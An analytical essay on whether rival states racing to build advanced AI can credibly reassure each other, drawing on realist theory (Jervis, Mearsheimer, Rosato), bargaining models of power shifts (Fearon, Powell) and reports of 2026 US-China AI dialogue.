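# Uncertainty about future intentions as an objection to reassurance between AI rivals

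## Reassurance between AI rivals and the doubt about future intentions

In international politics, reassurance is the use of words or actions to convince a rival that one will not exploit or attack it. States that compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to attempt it, because each may fear that the other will use a lead in AI to dominate. An old objection from the study of armies and alliances holds that reassurance cannot work, because even a state that promises honestly can report only what it wants at the time.

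Suppose two states, A and B, are both building advanced AI, and A's developers are about a year ahead. A's government announces that it will never use a future lead against B, whether by breaking into B's networks, disabling B's forces or dictating terms by threatening to do so. B's government has to decide whether to rely on this promise. Relying on it could mean slowing B's own AI programme to test its systems more carefully, or refusing to let its generals sabotage A's data centres. If B does so and A keeps its word, B avoids an expensive and dangerous race, but if A breaks its word five years later, B has lost five years in which it could have prepared.

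B has to estimate both A's capabilities and A's intentions. A's capabilities are what A is able to do, whatever it intends, and B can get some idea of them from A's chips, power stations and published models. A's intentions are what A plans or would choose to do with its power, now or later. The definition includes what A would choose because A's leaders may have no plan for a situation they have never been in, and B still needs to know what they would do in it.

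If A and B were companies, B could ask for a contract and sue A for breaching it, but states have no court that can enforce their promises to each other. Scholars call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, a term that here does not mean disorder. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such measures. B therefore has to assume that no one will step in if A breaks its promise.

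Anarchy also produces the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. Suppose A and B both want only to be safe, and B trains a model to find flaws in its own software so that it can repair them. The same model will also find flaws in A's software. A's officials see the model as a weapon and speed up their own work, which B's officials take as a sign that the promise was insincere.

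Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds this dynamic between the United States and China. Xiao argues that talk of a race encourages policymakers to read even defensive measures as offensive. With AI, a system failure may also look just like a deliberate act, and the systems' speed leaves little time to tell the two apart. In the case above, a faulty model of A's that knocked out part of B's power grid would look to B like the broken promise. Xiao recommends small practical steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises on system failure and channels for reporting incidents, and claims only that they would build a minimal level of trust, enough to manage risks. These steps would help B to read A's present conduct correctly. They would do much less to ease B's worry about what A may choose later, which could remain even if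 B understood today's A perfectly.

### Three doubts about one promise

B's advisers might distrust A's promise for three reasons, which people often run together although they call for different remedies.

One adviser suspects that A's promise is a deception meant to slow B down, and that A's government already plans to exploit its lead. Whatever the truth is, it exists now, in A's files and in the minds of A's leaders. A spy or a defector could reveal it, and so could a demand for a concession that only an honest government would accept.

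Another adviser believes A entirely but worries that its intentions might change. An election, a coup or a war elsewhere may put different people in charge of A, or give the same people different aims. B cannot learn these future intentions by spying because they do not exist yet. A's present leaders do not know what their successors will want, and may not know what they themselves will want once they have the lead.

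A third adviser thinks that A is sincere and that its aims won't change, but still predicts that A will break its word. Say the two states dispute a stretch of border that A has always wanted but never thought worth a war. With a large enough lead in AI, A could take it by disrupting B's networks for a week. A would want the land no more than before, but it would no longer need a war to get it. This is a power shift, a change in relative capabilities that alters what each side could gain by force. It creates a commitment problem, in which A cannot make B believe its promise because A will later gain by breaking it. A's leaders may foresee the temptation and sincerely want to bind themselves, but if they can find no way to do so, they cannot give B a promise it can rely on.

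Changed intentions and the commitment problem can reinforce each other, since a state that can coerce others easily may come to want things it had never considered demanding, but they are still worth distinguishing. An agreement that capped A's lead at its present size would deal with the border case, because force would be no easier for A to use than it is now. It would not stop a new government in A from deciding that the border was worth a war, though it would limit the damage that government could do.

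An example with invented numbers shows how much doubts about deception differ from doubts about change. Suppose B's analysts put the chance that A is sincere today at 95%, and a sincere A has a 3% chance each year of turning permanently aggressive. The chance that A is still restrained after 20 years is then 0.95 × 0.97²⁰, or about 52%. If a perfect spy confirmed that A is sincere today, that chance would rise only to 54%. If B had no spy but could remove the yearly risk of change, it would rise to 95%. Over a single year, the spy helps more. The chance starts at 92% and rises to 97% with the spy, compared with 95% if the risk of change is removed. How much the doubt about change matters therefore depends on how long B must rely on the promise and how likely A is to change in that time. Neither is easy to estimate for a real state.

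The objection is that even a sincere promise from A shows B only what A's government intends now. Those intentions may change after B has relied on the promise, and under anarchy nobody can make A honour it. B therefore cannot safely rely on the promise for its security. The stakes would be highest if AI could give A a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so, because B would then have no chance to correct its mistake.

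Three groups of scholars have the most to say about this objection. Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and insecurity under anarchy, press the objection and advise B to judge A by what it can do. Institutionalists hold that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate under anarchy. They would advise B to consider what A would lose by cheating and how soon B would notice. Bargaining theorists treat war as the failure of a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting, and build formal models of why such deals fail. Many of them worry more about the commitment problem than about changed intentions, because a shift in power can break a deal even if neither state's aims change.

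### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the nearest real counterparts to A and B, held talks on AI in 2026. President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the meeting helped put AI questions on a more pragmatic footing, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In September, officials from both countries held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

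President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, turned this into a standing arrangement. The Chinese list of results, published in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a China-US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between two leaders can.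 This hope bears on changed intentions in particular, because offices with an established routine may continue it after the leaders are gone.

So far the routine hardly exists. The two governments do not use the same name for the talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text keeps "AI". China also treats the bilateral talks as one forum among several. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the talks and named the United Nations as the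 main channel for governing AI.

Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported a November speech in which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the incident channel should let either side promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements leave open who would staff the channel, which incidents would count and what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wanted the November session to settle similar questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast, and what should follow if a side fails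 to report. It argued that the channel must not remain a verbal understanding.

It is uncertain whether that session took place. China's foreign ministry was asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and it referred the questioner to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent said in his speech that work had begun on a new round of dialogue, which need not mean a meeting. On 17 November EconoTimes noted that the governments had announced no date. A week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue only as set for November. None of these reports lists participants or gives a result. Officials may have met privately, but any agreement they reached cannot yet reassure people who were not there.

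A statement about weapons did follow when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent described the outcome on American television the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions that do not quite agree. He said both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would leave out most of what armed forces do in a day. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when a machine gives the prompt. The report rests on Bessent's account and cites neither a joint text nor a Chinese confirmation.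 More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding consists of words. The AI Dialogue and the incident channel will be working procedures once they are staffed, and the military memorandum will be another if the two armed forces sign it. These procedures mostly address the danger that Xiao describes, in which one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack. Regular meetings might also make a lie slightly harder to keep up. None of the four arrangements limits capabilities. Neither government has accepted a ceiling on the computing power it uses, the models it trains or the autonomous weapons it builds, and the Shenzhen understanding restricts only how the two sides use such weapons.

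The only measure in those weeks that concerned capabilities was unilateral. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In the same interview in which he welcomed the understanding on human control, Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between these positions, and there need not be one. But his government was acting as the objection would lead one to expect, accepting a promise about the use of AI while relying on staying ahead for its security. A Chinese official reading the interview would face exactly B's problem. The understanding on human control has no published text and no inspectors. A later president could drop it with an order to the armed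 forces, and Beijing might learn of the change only when the weapons began to behave differently.

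## The realist argument, premise by premise

Realists made this argument about armies and borders long before anyone applied it to AI, and they often leave one of its steps unstated. In terms of A and B, it has six premises and a conclusion:

1. No authority above A and B will protect B if A breaks its promise.
2. A has, or may gain, the means to do B serious harm.
3. B wants above all to survive as an independent state, and chooses its policies accordingly.
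4. A's intentions may change after B has relied on the promise, and B cannot know in advance whether they will.
5. If B holds back now, it may be too weak to protect itself when A changes, and it cannot get the lost years back.
6. A's capabilities change slowly and visibly enough for B to plan on them.

Conclusion: B should judge A by its capabilities and take every good opportunity to gain power over A, whatever A promises.

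B could accept only half of this conclusion, refusing to rely on A's promise for its survival but seeing no reason to seek power over A. Realists disagree about the second half. Offensive realists think that insecurity pushes states to gain as much power as they can, while defensive realists think that doing so usually backfires.

### Why B cannot know what A will want

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and each would rather share the stag than have a rabbit to himself. A hunter may still chase a passing rabbit if he suspects someone else will, because those who stay behind get nothing. Jervis thought cooperation was harder for states than for the hunters, partly because a state that supports the present order may become dissatisfied later. Even leaders committed to that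 order "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Leaders can change their minds or be replaced, values can shift, and new opportunities and dangers can arise.

A new opportunity can tempt a government whose aims have stayed the same, like the version of A that had always wanted a stretch of the border. Jervis's list therefore covers both changed intentions and the commitment problem, and later realists also often conflate the two.

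Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, assumed that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. His four other assumptions were that the international system is anarchic, and that states have some ability to attack each other, want to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. He did not assume that any state is aggressive. A state may be reliably peaceful, but others can't be certain of this because intentions can be "benign one day and malign the next". He argued that the five assumptions together give states reason to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power as they can.

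The realist argument depends heavily on its assumption about intentions. Mearsheimer (2006), in *Interview with John J. Mearsheimer (Part II)*, criticised fellow realist Kenneth Waltz for leaving it out. If states want only to survive and nobody suspects otherwise, they have no reason to fear each other, even under anarchy. Fear requires some chance that another state is aggressive or will become so. Mearsheimer said that no leader can rule that out, because the future intentions of other states are "simply unknowable".

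Mearsheimer's clearest case against a promise like A's is in *Interview with John J. Mearsheimer (Part I)* (2006). He doubted that states can send a convincing costly signal, an action that makes a statement about intentions more believable because it requires a sacrifice. A state might build only defensive weapons, for example, but he thought it almost impossible to tell them from offensive ones. He granted, for the sake of argument, that leaders who are content with the present order could prove it. Even so, after ten years they may change their minds, or aggressive leaders may replace them. By then, the states that trusted them may have passed up ten years of chances to gain power.

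Mearsheimer also said that critics would deal his theory "a mortal blow" if they showed that states can communicate their intentions to each other. His ten-year example implies that showing this for present intentions would not be enough.

Scholars of the English School hold that shared rules and norms restrain states even under anarchy. In *A Realist critique of the English School*, Copeland (2003) objected that leaders who are fairly sure another state is cooperative still know that it "may change its spots later on", so they must worry about how it will use any power it gains by cooperating with them. This gives B a reason to hesitate even over a deal that benefits both sides. For example, if the two states pooled their research on making AI reliable, A's models might also become more reliable in an attack.

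Copeland had used a similar argument against Alexander Wendt, who held that anarchy has no fixed effects because states learn from dealing with each other whether to act as friends or enemies. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* quotes Copeland's reply from 2000, that uncertainty about intentions "can be enough to lead security-seeking states to fight". He added that intentions may change for domestic reasons, regardless of how states have treated each other. For example, an economic crisis in A could bring a belligerent party to power even after twenty years of good relations with B. Copeland (2011) put "the problem of the future" in the title of his response to *Rational Theory of International Politics*, in which Glaser, a defensive realist, argues that rational states can often cooperate.

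Sebastian Rosato has taken this problem furthest. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know those plans, and they have reasons to hide or lie about them. But these obstacles "pale compared to the problem of divining future intentions". Even if B could read the minds of A's leaders, it would learn only what they plan today. Rosato lists technological innovation among the events that lead states to revise their intentions, so a breakthrough in AI could change A's intentions as well as its capabilities.

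In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Rosato also rejects the more modest view that a state's present intentions are a reliable guide to its later ones. The argument does not require this, because B can have useful evidence about A's future intentions without knowing them. In the earlier example, B knew that A was sincere and could infer a great deal from this about the next year, though much less about the next 20.

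How quickly intentions change also depends on whose intentions they are. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, thought Rosato had left unclear how the intentions of several decision-makers combine into the intention of a state. If A's policy depends on one president, an election can reverse it overnight. But if an attack needs the cooperation of hundreds of officers and officials, a new president may take years to win them over, and one of them may warn B. AI could shorten that delay if it did the work of many of those officials.

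### The premise about capabilities

Realists who think that B cannot know A's future intentions advise B to base its plans on A's capabilities instead. This helps only if B can forecast A's capabilities better than A's intentions, which it could not do if capabilities could change as suddenly and secretly as intentions. The argument therefore needs the premise that capabilities change slowly and visibly.

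For armies and economies, the premise is often reasonable. Mearsheimer relied on it when interviewers asked whether American troops could safely leave Europe, given that an ambitious Russia might move west in 20 or 30 years. He replied that this was "definitely not going to happen", because Russia had half the population of the former Soviet Union and a struggling economy. He treated this forecast of Russia's power as enough, without claiming to know what its leaders would want decades later.

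Mearsheimer was less confident elsewhere that power changes slowly. In 1994 he explained that states fear cheating on military agreements because "the nature of military weaponry allows for rapid shifts in the balance of power", which a cheating state could use to inflict a decisive defeat. But a shift that rapid would also surprise a state that had ignored promises and carefully counted its rival's weapons. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, also points out that intelligence analysts are uncertain about other states' capabilities as well as their intentions.

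B may also use A's capabilities as evidence of A's intentions. Yarhi-Milo describes a school of thought that recommends this and gives particular weight to significant changes in armament, such as a unilateral cut. A cut reduces a state's ability to fight, which suggests that it does not plan to. If A dismantled half its data centres, B would learn something about A's plans, provided B could check that A had not moved the chips elsewhere.

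Slow changes in capabilities also make trust safer. Jervis observed that a state that can survive being cheated has time to see what others do before it responds. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and still stop it, because Britain was an island with stable politics. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. B is in Britain's position if A would need five years to build a usable weapon after breaking its promise and B would notice within a year. B could then accept the promise, watch A and start arming if A does.

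If A could act before B had time to respond, B would be worse off than Austria. Neither A's word nor an accurate measurement of A's present strength would protect B. The realist advice is most useful when B can see A's lead clearly but would need many years to catch up, as in Mearsheimer's ten-year example, where states may see exactly what they face and still lack the time to prepare for it.

Jervis's account of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb shows how much can depend on this margin of time. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Both sides could agree that Soviet intentions were uncertain and still disagree about the bomb, because they estimated the harm from a Soviet lead differently.

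With AI, the answer may depend on which capability B is watching. A's data centres take time to build and are hard to hide. But a better training method can spread among them in an afternoon, and B might learn of it only when A uses the results.

### From a possible betrayal to a policy

Even if B accepts all six premises, it must still decide how much weight to give a possible betrayal. Realists disagree about this, as Stephen Brooks pointed out in *Dueling Realisms* (1997). Some hold that the mere possibility of attack determines what states do, so they prepare for the worst. Others hold that states weigh the probability of attack against the downsides of preparing for it, including the harm to their economies.

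Mearsheimer wrote in 1994 that no one can divine intentions "with 100 percent certainty", which few people would dispute. Wendt accepted this and Mearsheimer's other four assumptions but still rejected his kind of realism. He thought that the international system also shapes what states are, so the five assumptions don't determine whether two states become enemies.

Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, argues that the assumption about uncertainty is either untenable or too weak to support the theory, depending on how one reads it. The objection is persuasive here. If the assumption means that B has no idea what A will do, it is false, since B can tell an old ally from a sworn enemy. If it means only that B cannot be certain, it is true of every state and gives B no particular reason to race against A.

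Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on probability. Racing loses B 10 units in money and accidents. If A turns aggressive, B loses another 30 units if it has raced, and 100 if it has relied on the promise. If p is the chance that A turns aggressive, B's average loss is 100p if it relies on the promise and 10 + 30p if it races. B therefore loses less on average by relying on the promise as long as p is below 10/70, or about 14%. In the earlier example, the chance that A was not restrained was 8% after one year and 48% after 20. If the losses stay the same, B should rely on the promise for a year but not for 20.

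The two kinds of realist behave more alike when the possible loss is larger. If an unprepared B would lose 1,000 units from betrayal, because A would have a decisive strategic advantage, relying on A has the lower expected loss only when p is below about 1%. B could hardly ever show that the risk was so low, so it would behave much as if the mere possibility of betrayal were enough reason to race. But this result assumes that racing would still limit B's loss to 30 units. If A would win the race anyway, racing might reduce B's loss very little.

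Racing can also make A more dangerous, which is one reason Glaser thinks rational states should often cooperate. With the same losses as before and a 20% chance that A turns aggressive, B loses 16 units on average by racing and 20 by relying on A's promise, so B should race. But if racing frightens A and raises the chance to 40%, B loses an average of 22 units by racing and would have done better to rely on the promise.

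Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, replied by accepting Glaser's theory for the sake of argument and asking what would happen to the first states that followed it. Glaser believes that states often behave recklessly, so these first states would have dangerous neighbours, or might acquire them later. Mearsheimer argued that they would therefore need to be especially powerful. He wrote that a rational state should seriously consider preventive war, begun to avoid facing a stronger rival later, if another state is gaining strength and could eventually try to dominate. He also conceded that if such a state went on the offensive, its reckless rivals would probably feel more threatened and respond more aggressively, which is much the same danger as in the example above. B cannot judge from its uncertainty about A's intentions whether the added power would be worth the added hostility.

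In particular cases, Mearsheimer has weighed the costs and usually advised against preventive war. Interviewers asked him in 2004 whether his own logic had justified invading Iraq, since nobody could know what would become of Iraqi nuclear weapons in 10 or 15 years. He answered that he would have preferred Iraq to have no nuclear weapons, but that containment looked much better than preventive war once he weighed costs against benefits. He thought the same calculation had applied to the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War, and expected it to apply to Iran and North Korea. In remarks published by HuffPost, he also recommended containing China and called preventive war against it "remarkably foolish".

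To make the calculation for Iraq, Mearsheimer had to judge its government's future intentions, in the sense of what it would choose to do with its power. He thought it highly unlikely that Saddam Hussein would give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, because the United States might find out and would then destroy him. He based this judgement on Saddam's interests and gave no weight to his promises. B could reason about A in the same way. It may not know who will govern A in ten years, but it can expect almost any government to avoid an attack that would ruin its own country.

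Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, sees a wider pattern: Mearsheimer's theory limits policymakers but offers them little help with the consequences, and his public commentary departs from it. A realist could answer that containment is still a policy of distrust, since Mearsheimer never proposed relying on Iraq's word and weighed drawbacks only to choose among ways of guarding against Iraq. This answer defends the advice not to stake survival on a promise, but it does not show that B should take every opportunity to gain power, because Mearsheimer opposed taking an opportunity to remove a potential threat when he thought the drawbacks were too great.

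### How much evidence about intentions is enough

Other critics have questioned whether intentions are as hard to judge as Rosato thinks. *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responds to an article Rosato published the previous winter and includes his reply. The critics already had different accounts of how states learn about each other. Glaser and Andrew Kydd had developed theories in which states learn from costly actions. Mark Haas had argued that leaders judge other states by how far their ideologies differ from their own, and John Owen had argued that liberal states tend to trust those they recognise as liberal.

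Rosato rejects all these sources of confidence. He argues that great powers seldom make large cuts in their forces, because the cuts would leave them vulnerable, and that they have too many military tasks to arm only for defence. He disputes the idea that shared ideology brings trust by citing the First World War, in which Germany fought four other great powers that he classes as liberal. He also doubts that peaceful voters restrain democratic leaders, because leaders have better information than the public and can use it to get their way. His evidence is strongest against treating any one of these signs as a guarantee, since a sign that sometimes misleads can still be informative.

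Several such signs might therefore add up, a possibility that Rosato considers and rejects in *Against Optimism*. Suppose B begins with even odds that A is restrained and finds five independent clues, each twice as likely to come from a restrained A as from an aggressive one. The odds double five times, to 32 to 1, which makes B about 97% confident that A is restrained. This calculation depends on the clues being independent. Rosato stresses that a state planning aggression may try to appear peaceful. Such a state could stage all five clues together, and they might then be worth little more than one. B should therefore give most weight to actions that an aggressive A would lose too much by faking.

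Even if B is 97% confident in A's current intentions, that does not reduce the risk that they will change in any given year. Evidence about ideology or political institutions may help more with this problem than evidence about a particular leader, since constitutions usually outlast governments. If A's courts and legislature restrain whoever holds office, B mainly has to forecast whether those institutions will survive. Rosato would reply that domestic politics is always changing and that democracies have been no more peaceful than other states.

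Some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of how confident a state needs to be. Rosato concludes that great powers can almost never trust each other. With the first set of invented numbers, B needed to be about 86% sure that A would stay restrained, and with the set that had a much larger loss, it needed to be 99% sure. States may hardly ever reach 99%, consistent with Rosato's view, and still know enough to make many agreements with less at stake, consistent with Glaser's and Kydd's. B would need much less confidence to accept a promise not to interfere with its power grid for the next year than to accept a promise never to use superintelligence against it.

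### The argument applied to AI

Rosato's 2015 forecast of intense competition between the United States and China concerned armies and alliances. In *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System* (2019), Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI. On this view, states that cannot be sure of each other's intentions will compete for AI, which might allow one of them to dominate the world.

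In the 2004 interview, Mearsheimer said that dominating the whole world was virtually impossible, because a state would have to move and supply huge armies across the oceans. That would limit how much B could lose by trusting the wrong state. AI might remove this limit, because A could attack B's networks without sending an army overseas. But Mearsheimer also thought that the American government had failed in Iraq partly because it expected advanced aircraft and precision weapons to make up for a small army. Similarly, A might disable B's forces in a week but still need many troops to govern B.

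Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defend a policy that does not depend on B believing A's promise. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed it earlier that year as "mutual assured AI malfunction". States would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it. B would need to know whether A was close to building superintelligence and be able to stop A in time, but would not need to know what A's future leaders would do with it.

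This follows the realist advice to plan based on capabilities, and it works only if A's progress is visible early enough. It also requires A to rely on a promise from B, because A has little reason to keep its projects within agreed limits unless it expects B to leave the permitted projects alone. B's next government might sabotage those projects too, and A can't foresee that government's intentions any better than B can foresee A's.

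## Bargaining models of a rapid shift in power

Realists are quick to infer conflict from insecurity. Bargaining theorists find that inference puzzling, because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If A and B could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to a similar division beforehand and avoid the destruction.

### Why a bargain should always exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two players who can split $100 if they agree on how. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Unequal strength does not change this. If player A had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to A and nothing to player B, and both would prefer a split that gave A $80.

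The argument assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide what they are disputing. Fearon concluded that anarchy alone cannot explain war. Under anarchy, nothing stops a state from attacking, but that does not explain why a state would choose such a destructive way to get its share.

James Fearon found two convincing explanations for war between rational states. The first is that each state has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both states prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

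Fearon thought a prize that cannot be divided was a possible third explanation for war, though a less convincing one. Being first to build superintelligence might look like such a prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that two states could always draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

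### When a power shift defeats every bargain

Suppose A and B share something, such as territory or a market, that yields a total benefit of 1 each year. If B goes to war now, it wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. B's losses from the war are equivalent to c a year, so B can expect an average of p − c a year from fighting. B values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, so fighting now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) in total.

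Next year, A's progress in AI will permanently reduce B's chance of winning by Δ. A will then offer B only p − Δ − c a year, just enough to stop B from fighting. A would still like to buy peace today, while B is strong, but the most it can give B this year is everything there is. If B accepts that, it gets:

1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ)

B prefers war if (p − c)/(1 − δ) is larger than this sum. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for war:

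Δ > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − p + c)

If δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.067, so B will fight if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 7 percentage points in a year.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war will drop from 0.5 to 0.2 in one step. War now is worth 4 to B, while getting everything this year and accepting A's terms afterwards is worth only 1.9. To match the value of war, A would have to give B 3.1 this year, more than three times the total available. Yet if war does as much damage to A as to B, a permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each of them, compared with 4 for war. They cannot have that split because A, once stronger, could take 0.9 a year and leave B with 0.1.

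If the same fall comes in six yearly steps of 0.05, A can prevent war every year by giving B 0.85 in the first year, 0.80 in the second and so on down to 0.60 in the sixth, then 0.10 a year from the seventh. The slower shift avoids the war, but B still ends up as weak as after the sudden fall, with just as small a share.

These steps work because each takes a year. If B lost 0.05 a month instead, the loss would be almost ten times the monthly threshold, which is only about 0.005 at the same yearly discount. Progress in AI that looks gradual to engineers could still be too sudden for a bargain. Patience makes bargaining harder because B gives more weight to all the poor years ahead. With δ = 0.99, the yearly threshold drops to 0.006.

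In Fearon's version, A also makes the demands, but B bears the cost of war once instead of every year. His condition is the same as the one above if that single cost equals c/(1 − δ), which in the example is one full year's benefit. In Powell's version, B, the declining state, makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war and has more reason to stay at peace. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, Powell's threshold for war is a fall of about 0.18. A fall of 0.30 therefore leads to war in both versions, but a fall of 0.10 leads to war only in Fearon's.

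Powell also showed that the mechanism behind preventive war appears in models of coups, prolonged civil wars and surprise attacks. In each, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save.

### Managing the shift instead of reading minds

A's aims never change in this example, as in the border dispute, and B knows them perfectly. As Fearon stressed, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not expect A to attack. Uncertainty about intentions can add to the danger, but the bargain would fail even if B had perfect knowledge of A's future aims, which Rosato thinks no state can have.

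Better knowledge of a rival's intentions can even make war more likely. Powell argued that in 1939 Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims and therefore more willing to fight. If B learned for certain that A would make full use of its lead, B would have more reason to strike early.

A therefore has to reassure B by reducing Δ, which it can do by developing its most dangerous capabilities more slowly or by letting B share in them. A statement of good intentions leaves Δ unchanged. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an interest in limiting or giving away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He saw the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

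Sharing AI is harder than sharing land. If A lets B use its models through servers that A controls, A can cut B off when it decides to coerce B, so B's chance of winning still falls. If A instead hands over the models themselves, it cannot take them back, but B might improve on them and move ahead. Fearon described a similar difficulty with strategic territory, where a small concession can strengthen the other side enough for it to demand more. Finland refused to cede a few islands to Stalin in 1939 partly for this reason.

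Paying B a large sum in advance has a related weakness: if B can keep the money only as long as A allows, B will count on only the part it can spend before the shift. Compensation is worth more if it keeps B strong. For example, A might drop its objections to B building more missile submarines, which would still protect B if A's government changed.

A limit on A's pace is itself a promise that a future government could break. But B could wait and watch, as Britain did after the Napoleonic Wars, provided it could see the breach and respond before much power had shifted. In the model, B therefore has to judge how fast A can move and how soon it would notice, rather than what A will want.

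B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than give up any of its present share, A would gain no leverage from its new strength and B would have no reason to fight now. But A knows that B, once weaker, would rather give in than fight.

### Shifts that B cannot foresee or see

Real governments would not know in advance that AI will reduce their chance of winning by 0.30. Suppose B thinks A might make a breakthrough next year that would have this effect. The expected fall in B's chance of winning is then 0.30 times the probability of the breakthrough, which exceeds the threshold of 0.067 once that probability passes about 22%. B might therefore fight over a breakthrough it considers unlikely.

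Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large shifts in power result from military investments that a state chooses to make, and that it matters a great deal whether its rival can see them. If B would see A starting a dangerous programme and could attack before it was complete, A would gain nothing by starting it. The threat of preventive war then keeps the peace without B having to carry it out.

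If A can hide the programme, it may be tempted to present B with a finished weapon. B knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, as Debs and Monteiro thought the United States had done in Iraq in 2003. They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. An easy and reliable strike is worth making on weaker evidence, so it is more often a mistake.

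For AI, this makes secrecy about present capabilities dangerous in itself. If A has no hidden programme but cannot prove it, B may treat A much as if it had one. A could bring B's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough below 22% by opening its laboratories, even if it could say nothing reliable about its intentions ten years from now. But openness would give B a reason to attack if it revealed the breakthrough B feared.

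### Models of the AI race

Some recent models deal with AI directly, but they are mostly about whether states will race rather than whether a power shift will lead to war. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that does less to manage risks. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. That country receives a payoff for leading, and the other receives a payoff for adopting the technology later.

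Abraham and colleagues found that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, both countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

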